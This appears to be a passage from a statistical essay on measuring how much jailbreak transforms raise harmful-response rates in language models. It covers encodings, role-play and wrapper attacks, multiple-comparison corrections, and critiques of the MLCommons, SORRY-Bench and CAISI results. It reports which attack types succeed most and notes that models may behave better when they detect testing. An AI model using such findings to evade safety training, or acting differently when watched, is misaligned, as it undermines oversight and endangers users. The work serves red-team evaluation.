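| Shift the odds by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Happen less than 5% of the time at the higher rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

The invented suite could provide some evidence against a baseline of 1%, but almost none against a baseline of 0.01%. When harm is fairly common, a result with no harmful responses is more informative than critics of benchmarks tend to acknowledge. Even finding only one harmful response in 520 prompts favors a baseline of 0.5% over 1%, because we would expect about five at 1%.

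These figures assume that the prompts are roughly independent, so a clean result is weaker evidence when prompts come from templates or responses are repeated. They also assume a fixed judging rule, because a stricter judge counts more responses as harmful and so changes the rate being measured. If a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better, a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

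The prompts must also represent the ones that matter. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts puts no upper limit on the harm rate for another, unless there is independent reason to think the two rates are linked. A target that refuses all 200 plain requests could still answer them all in Base64.

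## Comparing many encodings with one baseline

Few suites test only one encoding. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a system from the authors' own company that offers more than 450 prompt transforms, from Base64 and Morse to role-play and translation. The more transforms a team compares with the same plain prompts, the more likely a useless one will look effective by chance.

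At the usual threshold of 0.05, a test of a useless encoding gives a false finding up to 5% of the time. For m useless encodings tested independently at exactly that rate, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^m

With 20 encodings, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. With 450, a false finding is virtually certain, and the team should expect 22 or 23. The exact McNemar test typically has a false-alarm rate of about 2%, which would lower the chance for 20 encodings to 33%. That is still high for a report that presents every finding as established.

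### Correcting for the number of tests

Suppose the invented suite tests 20 encodings once each on its 200 seed prompts, and six of them have exact p-values below 0.05. The last three columns give the highest p-value that passes under three common corrections:

| Rank | Encoding | Gained | Lost | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Leetspeak | 14 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
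| 2 | Base64 | 18 | 4 | 0.0043 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | Pig Latin | 8 | 0 | 0.0078 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | Atbash | 20 | 6 | 0.0094 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | Morse | 24 | 10 | 0.024 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |
| 6 | ROT13 | 10 | 2 | 0.039 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0150 |

With 20 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for each test from 0.05 to 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The chance of at least one false finding is then at most 0.05, however the tests are related, because it can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. Base64's p-value of 0.004 was strong evidence when Base64 was the only encoding tested, but only leetspeak meets the corrected threshold.

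Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never produces fewer findings. The team compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20. If it passes, the team compares the next smallest with 0.05/19, the one after that with 0.05/18, and so on until one fails. The threshold can rise because, if leetspeak works, only 19 encodings remain that could produce a false finding. Here the method stops at Base64. With the mid-p version of McNemar's test, Base64's p-value would be 0.00260, which passes Holm's second threshold of 0.00263 but fails Bonferroni's 0.0025. Because results can fall this close to a threshold, the team has to choose its test and correction before it sees them.

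The Benjamini-Hochberg method starts at the other end of the list. The threshold for rank i is i × 0.05/20. The team finds the last encoding that meets its threshold and counts it and everything above it as findings. Atbash passes at rank 4, so there are four findings, including Pig Latin, which narrowly misses its own threshold. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that, for independent tests, this method keeps the false discovery rate (the average share of findings that are false) at or below 5%. Later work extended the proof to tests with some kinds of positive correlation. The 5% limit applies to the average over many suites, so one of these four findings could still be false.

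Dunnett's method, from 1955, compares several treatments with one control. It divides each uplift by its standard error and calculates how large the largest of the 20 ratios would be by chance, given that they all share a control. If every pair of uplifts has a correlation of 0.5, an uplift must be about 2.91 standard errors from zero to be significant, compared with 3.02 under Bonferroni. The large-sample version of McNemar's test gives 14/√22, or 2.98, for Base64, which is significant under Dunnett's method but not under Bonferroni. The result is borderline because Base64's exact p-value is still above 0.0036, the p-value that corresponds to 2.91 standard errors.

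The correlations in a real suite won't all be 0.5, but the team can get the cutoff from its own data. It draws 200 seed prompts at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's 21 labels together, and recalculates the uplifts. It then records the largest change from the original uplifts, measured in standard errors. The team repeats this a few thousand times and uses the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cutoff.

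The methods protect different claims:

| Correction | Findings | What the team can claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | An encoding that the team singled out in advance has an effect |
| Bonferroni or Holm | 1 | The list probably contains no false findings |
| Dunnett | 2 | The same, for comparisons with the baseline only |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 4 | Most of the list is probably right |

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, criticizes the habit of using Bonferroni when comparisons share the same test items, because the comparisons then depend strongly on each other and Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be. Bonferroni is only slightly too strict when the shared control is the only source of dependence. Nguyen, Hees and Hofner (2023), in *Platform Trials*, simulated trials of three treatments that had no effect and found at least one false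 positive 12.5% of the time with no correction, 4.4% with Bonferroni and 4.9% with Dunnett.

### When the aim is to find leads

A red team that only wants to know which encodings deserve a closer look has good reason not to correct for multiple comparisons, because checking a false lead takes a few hundred queries, while a missed weakness may stay in the product. For an uplift of 7 points with 11% discordant pairs, 200 seed prompts give an 85% chance of detection at the 0.05 threshold, but only 48% at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. Reaching 80% at the Bonferroni threshold would take about 330 seed prompts.

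Medical researchers have long had a version of this argument. Nguyen, Hees and Hofner describe a proposed trial in which three sponsors would test their drugs against one control group. The sponsors saw this as three separate trials and wanted no correction. The European Medicines Agency asked for one because the shared control linked the three decisions. Opponents of correction, including Rothman in 1990 and Perneger in 1998, also argue that nobody can say which tests belong to the "family". For example, if the team tested seven other encodings last month, it is unclear whether it should divide its significance threshold by 20 or by 27.

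Nguyen, Hees and Hofner cite the reply that the choice of family is partly subjective but not completely arbitrary. For a red team, the sensible family is the set of tests behind one claim. The claim "at least one of our encodings beats the baseline" rests on all 20 tests. A claim about Base64 alone rests on one test if the team planned it that way. But if the team ran 20 tests and then wrote up Base64 as if it were the only one, it has hidden the other 19 chances it had to find a success.

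The team can also search and confirm in separate stages. It treats the six uncorrected results as leads and retests them on 200 fresh seed prompts, with a threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.0083. This takes 1,400 queries, including a new plain run, and the correction covers six tests instead of 20.

### One unlucky baseline run

All 20 uplifts use the same baseline, so an error in it affects them all. If the true baseline rate is 5%, the plain run should produce about 10 harmful responses, but it could easily produce 7 by chance. With 7, every uplift would be 1.5 points too high. A useless encoding would appear to add 1.5 points on average, and several borderline encodings might pass together.

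Nguyen, Hees and Hofner simulated this "random low" with 150 patients per group and three useless treatments, comparing one shared control group with a separate group for each treatment:

| False positives, no correction | Shared control | Separate controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one | 12.5% | 14.0% |
| At least two | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.30% | 0.01% |
| Average number per trial | 0.15 | 0.15 |

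Sharing the control makes it less likely that any false positive occurs, but much more likely that several occur together. With equal group sizes, any two comparisons have a correlation of 0.5, because half of the variance in each comes from the shared control. For 20 encodings that have no effect, the chance of at least one false positive is about 42%, compared with 64% if each had its own control, and the expected number is still one. Five encodings that barely pass are therefore weaker evidence that the target handles encoded text badly than five independent results would be.

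A baseline that is high by chance hides real effects across the whole suite. In the same simulations, sharing a control raised the chance of detecting all the effective treatments but lowered the chance of detecting at least one of them.

### How many times to send the plain prompts

Because every comparison uses the baseline, extra plain queries are worth more than extra queries for any one encoding. Suppose a team tests K encodings with n prompts each and uses n₀ prompts for the baseline, with all the samples independent and equally variable. The variance of each uplift is

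σ² × (1/n + 1/n₀)

Adding one prompt to every encoding costs K queries and reduces the variance by about σ²/n². Spending those K queries on the baseline reduces it by about K × σ²/n₀². The best allocation is the one where neither choice is better:

1/n² = K/n₀², so n₀ = √K × n

With 16 encodings, the baseline should get four times as many queries as each encoding. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) gives the control's share of the sample as 1/(1 + √K), which is a fifth when K = 16. With a budget of 3,400 queries, for example, an equal split gives each condition 200, while this allocation gives the baseline 680 and each encoding 170. The equal split would need 36% more queries for the same precision, according to the efficiency formula in *Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials* (Chandereng, Wei and Chappell, 2018).

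Chandereng and colleagues also cover unequal variances, which matter here because a rate near zero varies less than a higher one. The ratio becomes √K × σ₀/σ, where σ₀ and σ are the standard deviations of the plain and encoded labels. With 16 encodings, a baseline rate of 5% and encoded rates of 12%, the ratio is 4 × 0.22/0.32, or about 2.7.

A suite that sends the same 200 seed prompts in every condition can't apply the square-root rule directly, because it has no extra prompts for the baseline. It can send each prompt several times in plain English, which reduces the variation between answers to the same prompt but not the variation between prompts. The rule then applies only to the variation between answers. If plain and encoded answers are equally noisy, a suite with 16 encodings should send each prompt four times in plain English and once in each encoding.

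In the Base64 example, suppose two-thirds of the variance in the uplift comes from chance variation in the answers, split equally between plain and encoded ones. Using four plain queries per seed prompt instead of one narrows the margin of error on the uplift from ±4.5 to ±3.9 points, and an unlimited number would only narrow it to ±3.7. The suite as a whole benefits more, because chance variation in the plain answers shifts all the uplifts together, typically by 1.3 points with one plain query per seed prompt and by 0.7 with four. The team has to average the four labels, since a best-of-4 baseline would not be comparable to single encoded attempts.

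The square-root rule is optimal only for comparisons with the baseline, and only if all the encodings run at the same time. *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials* (2023) examines trials in which a second treatment starts later than the first, and finds allocations with more power than the rule gives. Such trials often compare a new treatment only with control patients who joined during the same period. Likewise, a team that ran its first encodings in March and adds five more in May should send the plain prompts again in May, since the target may have changed.

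### Why the top encoding looks too strong

Suppose all 20 encodings have a true uplift of exactly 5 points, and each measurement has an independent error of about 2.3 points. Some errors will be positive and some negative, and the encoding with the highest score will almost certainly be one with a large positive error. The largest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected top score is

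5 + 1.87 × 2.3 ≈ 9.3 points

Reporting this as the uplift of the "strongest encoding" would nearly double the true figure. The exaggeration grows with the number of encodings: the expected top score is 7.7 points with 5 encodings and about 12 with 450. If a shared baseline gives the errors a correlation of 0.5, the expected top score for 20 encodings falls to about 8, because the shared part of the error doesn't change the differences between scores. An unlucky baseline can still make every score too high or too low.

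Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) show in *Valuing Winners* that "exaggeration" covers more than one error. Suppose encoding X has the top measured score, 11 points, but its true uplift is 6, and encoding Y has the highest true uplift, 8. X's score is 5 points above its true uplift, which matters if the team publishes a figure for X. It is also 3 points above Y's true uplift, which matters if the team wants to know how much an attacker could gain from the best encoding. The 2-point difference between these errors is the regret, or the true uplift the team loses by picking X instead of Y.

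In simulations by Berman and colleagues, no correction was best for every purpose. The raw scores worked well for choosing a treatment, so a developer who can fix only one encoding this week can reasonably start with the highest-scoring one. For estimating the winner's value, they recommend cross-fitting when the treatments are similar. This means picking the winner on half of the data, measuring it on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. When one treatment is far ahead, the uncorrected score does best, because luck had little effect on which treatment won. Corrections also add noise, sometimes so much that the winner no longer clearly beats the control.

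For most red teams, the simplest remedy is to retest the winning encoding on new seed prompts. In the example, a new run with 200 prompts would give 5 points on average, with a margin of about ±4.5. The team also needs a new plain run, since part of the winner's score may come from a baseline that was low by chance. The team should report the new figure on its own, because averaging it with the old one would restore half of the exaggeration.

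If there are no fresh seed prompts, the team can widen the interval instead. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) starts from intervals that cover all the candidates at once. If all 20 intervals contain their true values, the winner's does too. With Bonferroni, the interval for a top score of 9.3 points runs from about 2 to 16, compared with 5 to 14 for the ordinary interval. The paper's method, the zoom correction, allocates less of the allowed error to encodings that had no realistic chance of coming first. Its interval extends further below the score than above it, and shrinks to nearly the ordinary one when the winner is far ahead.

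### Borrowing information from the other encodings

A team can also correct all 20 uplifts at once with a hierarchical model. This treats the true uplifts as draws from a common distribution, whose average and spread the model estimates from the data. Each measured uplift then moves towards the average:

estimate = average + B × (measured uplift − average)

B = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the spread of the true uplifts and s is the typical error of one measurement. Suppose the 20 measured uplifts average 5 points with a standard deviation of 3. If s is 2.3, measurement error accounts for 5.3 of the variance of 9. That leaves 3.7 for τ², so B is 3.7/9, or 0.41, and a top measured uplift of 9.3 points shrinks to 6.8. If the measured uplifts had a standard deviation of only 2.3, B would be zero and every estimate would be 5 points.

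A shared baseline changes this calculation because its error shifts every uplift equally and adds nothing to their spread. With a correlation of 0.5, s should be about 1.6, which raises B to 0.71 and the estimate to 8.0. Shrinkage can't correct a chance error in the baseline, because the average uplift is off by the same amount. A fuller model of the individual labels, with a difficulty for each seed prompt and an effect for each encoding, accounts for both the pairing and the shared baseline.

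*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes this partial pooling as a compromise between estimating each item separately and treating all items as identical. It helps most when some items have far fewer observations than others, as when a team stops testing an encoding early. The model's assumptions need checking, though. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted models with and without pooling to data on success in five laboratory tasks, and chose the pooled model because it predicted held-out data better.

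Shrinkage is a poor way to estimate the worst case. If 19 encodings do nothing and one defeats the target's filter, the statistical model will pull that one's estimated uplift towards zero. The team should report the raw uplifts beside the shrunken ones and retest any encoding whose raw uplift is far from the rest.

### Encodings that fail together

A suite of 20 encodings may amount to far fewer separate tests. For example, 12 of them could be Caesar ciphers that differ only in how far they shift the alphabet. A target that can't decode one of these ciphers will probably fail to decode most of the others, and training the target to refuse harmful requests written in one may lead it to refuse them in several.

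Suppose the 12 Caesar ciphers each have an uplift of 1 point and eight unrelated encodings each have an uplift of 8. The average over the 20 encodings is 3.8 points, but if the Caesar ciphers count as one family, the average over the nine families is 7.2. Adding more Caesar ciphers would lower the first average without making the target any safer. Claims such as "12 of 20 encodings had no significant effect" also depend on how many Caesar ciphers are included. A hierarchical model can allow for this by shrinking each encoding's estimate towards its family's average.

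Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, measured how much such grouping matters for prompts. They represented each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, grouped similar prompts, calculated one success rate per group, and averaged those rates with equal weight. On four sets of attack prompts from Garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner, treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

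Grouping also changed a comparison between two small open models. On prompts about terminal control codes, the plain averages gave success rates of 31% for Mamba-2.8B and 21% for Pythia-2.8B. Grouping changed the rates to 26% and 24%, and hand-labeled groups reversed the order, with 20% for Mamba and 23% for Pythia. Llewellyn and colleagues grouped prompts rather than encodings, and both models are far weaker than current ones. But the same arithmetic applies to encodings, so a ranking can depend on how many near-copies the suite contains.

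### Comparing two encodings directly

Base64 is a finding under Benjamini-Hochberg and ROT13 is not, but this doesn't show that Base64 is the stronger attack, because each test compared one encoding with the baseline. Both encodings ran on the same seed prompts, so the team can compare their rates directly, without the baseline. The rates are 12% for Base64 and 9% for ROT13. Suppose 15 seed prompts succeeded only in Base64 and 9 only in ROT13. McNemar's test on these 24 discordant pairs gives a p-value of 0.31, and the interval for the 3-point gap runs from about −2 to +8, so the data don't show which encoding is stronger. Checking whether the two uplifts' error bars overlap can't replace this test, as Arawjo also warns. If the encodings came with different wrappers, the gap reflects those as well.

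Comparing every pair of twenty encodings takes 190 tests. If all the encodings were equally strong, a 0.05 threshold could produce nine or ten false differences. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.00026. With errors like those in the Base64 and ROT13 example, two encodings would then have to differ by at least about 9 points to pass. Most rankings of encodings on 200 seed prompts therefore consist largely of statistical ties.

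### Putting intervals on ranks

A team can express these ties as a range of possible ranks for each encoding. *csranks* (2024), an R package that computes such ranges, starts from intervals for the differences that are wide enough to all hold at once. An encoding's range runs from one more than the number of clearly stronger encodings to 20 minus the number of clearly weaker ones. If no encoding is clearly stronger than Base64 and six are clearly weaker, Base64's range is 1 to 14. If no encodings clearly differ, every range is 1 to 20.

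The package can also produce a shortlist of candidates for the top few places. In Python, Arawjo's *evalstats* sorts conditions into rank bands that mark statistical ties. The usual rank intervals rely on large samples, so they may be too narrow when harmful responses are rare. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) gives intervals that hold in small samples, but they apply to data such as election polls, where each person picks one party. A seed prompt can succeed in several encodings at once, so that method doesn't carry over directly.

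A ranking of encodings can mislead when it is reported without intervals, as in Dheekonda and colleagues' test of Llama Scout, an open model from Meta. Dheekonda and colleagues report success rates of 80% with no transform and 75% with Base64, the lowest of the five conditions, and suggest that the model has some robustness to encodings. But the 5-point gap could be chance. Even if each condition covered all 68 of the test's goals, an unpaired interval for the gap would extend about 14 points to each side. The "no transform" condition also wasn't a plain baseline, because search algorithms were still rewriting the requests. Even a real gap would therefore measure the effect of adding Base64 to those algorithms, not to a plain request.

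## What published comparisons have found

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in October 2026, applies the design of the invented suite to real models. For the benchmark, Maple and colleagues sent harmful requests to eight open-weight models, both in plain form and after a transformation, and scored both sets of responses with the same judge. They calculate uplift, which they call the Resilience Gap, from the safe responses instead of the harmful ones, which gives the same number.

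### Prompts, models and attacks in v1.0

The benchmark has 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They come from a public practice set of about 12,000 prompts. MLCommons first tried these on 12 models. For each hazard, it kept the prompts that got harmful responses from at least two models, ranked them by how many models responded safely, and passed the top 75 to two reviewers. The reviewers picked 24 that were clear, short and easy to transform.

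This screening removes the requests that every model refuses and many of those that most models answer, so the baseline rates don't describe the hazards in general. Every prompt that passed had a harmful-output rate of at least 2 in 12 (16.7%) on the screening models, but the average on the eight benchmark models was 11.08%. The benchmark models may be safer than the screening models. Regression to the mean probably explains some of the fall too, but it doesn't bias the uplift as long as the baseline comes from new responses.

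MLCommons chose the models by recent downloads on Hugging Face, with at most one per developer in each of two size classes. It left out closed systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly because their terms of service may forbid adversarial testing.

The twelve attacks came from published work and community submissions, and MLCommons keeps their identities secret. The analysis excludes one attack because the judge couldn't process it. For each attack, the team tried several documented settings on about 15 other prompts and three models, then kept the settings with the highest ASR. The Resilience Gap therefore reflects well-tuned attacks and would probably be smaller with default settings.

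Tuning on separate prompts was sound, but one of the three tuning models, Qwen2.5-7B, is also one of the eight targets. It also helped write the prompts for one attack. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5-7B's gap may be too high. They calculate that dropping that attack would lower the model's ASR by at most a tenth of the distance between that ASR and 100%, which is 7 points for an ASR of 30%. This limit doesn't cover the effect of the tuning.

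The reported ASR is an average over all attacked responses, so using eleven attacks doesn't give the attacked condition a best-of-eleven advantage over the plain one. The benchmark has no condition that puts a wrapper around the plain request, so it can't separate the effect of an encoding from the effect of the instructions that come with it.

### Where the overall rise came from

The harmful-output rate rose from 11.08% in plain form to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The baseline matches 234 harmful responses out of 2,112, which is one response per seed prompt from each model. This count is inferred from the percentages, but all eleven hazard baselines fit it. Maple and colleagues don't report the number of attacked responses or how many prompts gained or lost a harmful response under attack, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the gap.

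The three models in the smaller class, which has a limit of 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points. Among the five larger ones, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, and three had negative gaps: Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Maple and colleagues don't state an average for the larger class, but if all eight models count equally, it follows from the other two averages:

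(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5 ≈ −0.5 points

On average, the attacks made the small models much less safe and hardly changed the large ones. Maple and colleagues call this difference preliminary. It is uncertain because the small class has only three models, one of which is Qwen, and because the result depends on where the boundary between the classes falls. Gemma 4 31B counts as large, although its name puts it right at the limit. Moving it to the small class would lower that class's average gap to less than 16 points.

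The published results can't show whether the negative gaps reflect real robustness or another cause, such as unreadable prompts. A model can also have a negative gap even if one attack works well on it. Suppose ten attacks each succeed 5% of the time on a model and an eleventh succeeds 60% of the time. The average is 10%, so a model with a baseline of 11% would have a gap of −1 point, but an attacker who knew about the eleventh attack would succeed with most requests. MLCommons publishes results for each type of attack only as averages across models, so nobody outside MLCommons can check whether this happened.

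### Results by hazard

The ratios in the last column are calculated from the published rates.

| Hazard | Plain | Under attack | Resilience Gap (points) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 | 10.7 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 | 4.9 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | +11.59 | 2.3 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | +9.58 | 2.3 |
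| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.57 | 2.8 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | +8.60 | 1.6 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | +8.29 | 1.7 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 | 1.2 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | +2.89 | 1.2 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | +1.99 | 1.1 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | 0.9 |

The ratio for violent crimes is the most striking figure in the table and the least reliable, because its baseline rests on only three harmful responses (1.56% of the 192 plain responses from 24 seed prompts and eight models). One fewer would have raised the ratio from 10.7 to 16, and one more would have lowered it to 8, while the gap would have changed by only half a percentage point. If the 192 responses were independent, the Wilson interval for the baseline would run from 0.5% to 4.5%, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to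 31 even if the rate under attack were exact. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the responses come from only 24 prompts.

The order of the hazards also depends on the measure. The attacks raised the harmful-response rate by more points for non-violent crimes than for child sexual exploitation (11.59 against 9.57), but the rate for child sexual exploitation grew more in proportion (2.8 times against 2.3). Small differences on either measure could be due to chance. For a hazard with a baseline near 10%, the plain rate has a margin of error of at least ±4 points from chance alone, so the data don't support a ranking of the five hazards with increases between 8 and 12 points.

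Harmful-output rates varied across hazards by almost 19 percentage points before the attacks, but by only 8 under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that models refuse requests about violence and weapons most reliably when the requests are plain, so an attack that disguises them has more refusals to overcome. This explanation is plausible, but judge errors could produce the same pattern. If the judge wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless responses to attacks for every hazard, the measured rate for violent crimes would rise from under 2% to about 15% even if the attacks produced no additional harmful answers.

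### The result for encodings

The most successful types of attack were role-play and templates, with an average ASR of 35.7%, and "wrappers and schemas", with 32.8%. Wrappers and schemas give the model a structured container for its answer, so "wrapper" here doesn't mean the instructions sent with an encoded request. Encoding and Unicode tricks were far less successful. Maple and colleagues report ASRs between 12.0% and 14.9% for these tricks, direct override instructions and two kinds of small text changes.

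Subtracting the overall baseline of 11.08% gives an uplift of 0.9 to 3.8 percentage points for the encoding category, compared with about 25 for role-play. The encoding uplift is well below the 20–30% that Promptfoo lists for Base64, if that range means points. The subtraction assumes that the encoding attacks covered the seed prompts evenly, which outsiders can't check because MLCommons doesn't publish which attack went with which prompt.

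The category is also too broad to give a figure for Base64 or any other single encoding. Maple and colleagues think the category's low rate may reflect models that couldn't decode the prompts. An average over eight models would hide a model that could decode them and complied, so a developer can't conclude from this result that encodings are a minor problem for its own model.

### A judge error rate that doesn't fit the results

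The judge in v1.0 is a group of language models that scores each response from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful behavior as acceptable and, separately, on whether it gives usable help. For most hazards, a response that scores 2 on either scale counts as harmful. A model can therefore fail by endorsing a crime without explaining how to commit it, and the Resilience Gap combines both kinds of failure.

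Maple and colleagues report that the judge missed 16.4% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the benchmark's own responses. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of harmful ones must flag at least 37.9% of any mixture of the two, but this judge flagged only 11.08% of the plain responses and 18.65% of the attacked ones. Correcting the measured rates for these errors would give impossible harmful-output rates of −59% and −42%.

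The most likely explanation is that the hand-labeled responses were much harder to judge than the benchmark's. The 859 hand-labeled responses came from 15 seed prompts, 10 attacks and 12 models, and may have included fewer plain refusals. The conflict would also disappear if 37.9% were the share of "harmful" labels that were wrong, but Maple and colleagues describe it as the share of safe responses that the judge flagged.

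If the judge flags harmful responses more often than safe ones, its false-positive rate can't exceed the measured harmful-output rate, which is 11.08% for plain responses and 18.65% for attacked ones. For plain requests about violent crimes, the limit is 1.56%. The judge's false-positive rate evidently depends heavily on the kind of response, which is the condition under which judge errors can create a false uplift.

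If the true rate was 8% with and without the attacks, and the judge caught 83.6% of the harmful responses, then false-positive rates of about 5% on plain responses and 13% on attacked ones would produce both published rates, and therefore the whole 7.57-point gap. This example doesn't show that the attacks had no effect, and the 21-point average for the small models would be harder to explain this way. But ruling out this explanation for the overall figure would require hand labels from both conditions.

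The labels are less certain than the agreement on the final verdict suggests. Nine people labeled the first 40 responses and agreed closely on the final verdict (reliability 0.88) but less on the two scales (0.54 and 0.63). One person labeled the rest. MLCommons also used the labels to choose between candidate judges, which would tend to make the chosen judge's error rates look slightly lower than they are.

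Maple and colleagues argue that the benchmark's grades cancel some of the judge's error, because the benchmark divides each model's harmful-output rate by that of a reference model. This helps only if the judge overstates or understates every rate by the same factor. Suppose the true rates are 1% for a model and 4% for the reference. The model's rate is a quarter of the reference's, so it is graded Very Good. If the judge also flags 5% of safe responses as harmful, the measured rates are 5.8% and 8.1%, and the model is graded only Good.

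### From 19.8 points to 7.6

MLCommons published an earlier version of the benchmark, v0.5, in October 2025. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that the average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and that 35 of them received a lower grade. A reader comparing 19.81 with 7.57 might conclude that models became much more resistant to jailbreaks within a year.

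Maple and colleagues warn against this reading because the two versions used different models, seed prompts, attacks and judges. According to MLCommons' description of the design, the v0.5 baseline used 1,200 prompts from a public demonstration set, covering twelve hazards. The later version used 264 screened prompts and left out one hazard. Readers also can't check whether any model appears in both versions, because MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* doesn't name the models it tested.

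The choice of models alone could account for much of the fall. The small models' average gap in v1.0, about 21 points, is close to the v0.5 figure, and the large models pulled the overall average down. MLCommons had planned to test ten models, five in each class, but the service hosting them changed its offering, and two didn't complete the evaluation. If both were small models with the average gap for that class, including them would have raised the overall gap from 7.6 to about 10 points.

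To measure progress, MLCommons would have to run the same seed prompts, attacks and judge on older and newer models. Even that would measure resistance only to those attacks, which developers may have trained against in the meantime.

### Other benchmarks and government tests

Three other published tests also deal with plain and transformed prompts. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, compared one set of harmful requests with 20 rewordings of it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025 and one from another Chinese developer, Z.ai, in 2026. The first set of results appears in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* and the second in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). They differ in whether a reader can calculate an uplift:

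| Source | Plain condition | Transformed condition | Does it allow an uplift? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maple and colleagues | 264 requests | The same requests under 11 attacks | Yes, overall and by hazard |
| Xie and colleagues | 440 requests | The same requests in 20 rewordings | Yes, for each rewording |
| NIST | No rate given | One common jailbreak | No |
| CAISI | 30 requests on hacking | The same requests with the best of 30 jailbreaks for each model | Only from a chart, and the choice of jailbreak favors the attack |

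### Twenty rewordings of the same requests

SORRY-Bench's design suits an uplift measurement well, though its results are now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier. Xie and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 44 topics, then produced 20 versions of each request, which added 8,800 prompts. The versions include slang, misspellings, questions, persuasion techniques, translations into languages such as Tamil and French, and encodings such as ASCII codes and a Caesar cipher. With 440 pairs for each version and as many discordant pairs as in the Base64 example, the margin of error on an uplift would be about ±3 points, compared with ±4.5 for the invented suite.

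Across more than 50 models, compliance rates varied significantly between versions. Xie and colleagues highlight the models' inconsistency with low-resource languages, technical terms and uncommon dialects.

The benchmark also shows that what counts as a "plain" request is partly a matter of choice. Xie and colleagues deliberately wrote every base request as a command, and treated the same request phrased as a question as one of the 20 transformations. A team that wrote its seed prompts as questions might measure a different baseline, and therefore a different uplift for every encoding. Either choice is acceptable, but uplifts measured from the two baselines wouldn't be comparable.

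Their judge counts a response as compliance only if it has substantial content that helps with the request. An answer that agrees but offers nothing useful counts as a refusal, and so does gibberish. This keeps empty answers from counting as successful attacks, but a cipher's ASR may be low because the model couldn't read it.

Most of the tested models answered requests on some of the 44 topics, such as legal advice. A developer that allows its model to give legal advice should leave those requests out of both the unmodified and the transformed conditions. Xie and colleagues made the list of topics detailed partly to allow such exclusions.

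More recent work with the benchmark shows how much one setting can change the baseline. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. They switched this "thinking" mode on and off without changing the model, and measured the share of final answers that their judge considered unsafe:

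| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% | +5.7 points |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.1 points |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% | +2.5 points |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 points |

Some responses contained no final answer, and Latif and colleagues didn't count these as refusals. Among requests that got an answer in both modes, the changes were 6.2, 9.2, 3.2 and 1.7 points, and paired tests found significant differences for the three smaller sizes. These are small models, but the effect is large enough to matter for any uplift measurement. If a team ran its plain prompts on the 1.7-billion-parameter model with thinking off and its encoded prompts with thinking on, an encoding with no effect could appear to have an uplift of 9 points, which is more than the overall gap in the MLCommons benchmark.

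Latif and colleagues also judged the visible reasoning separately, because a model can write harmful material there and then refuse in its final answer. A team that tests reasoning models has to decide whether such a response counts as harmful, and apply the same rule to the unmodified and transformed prompts.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

In September 2025, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, had responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models tested. These figures show a large and worrying difference in absolute risk, even without a baseline for unmodified requests.

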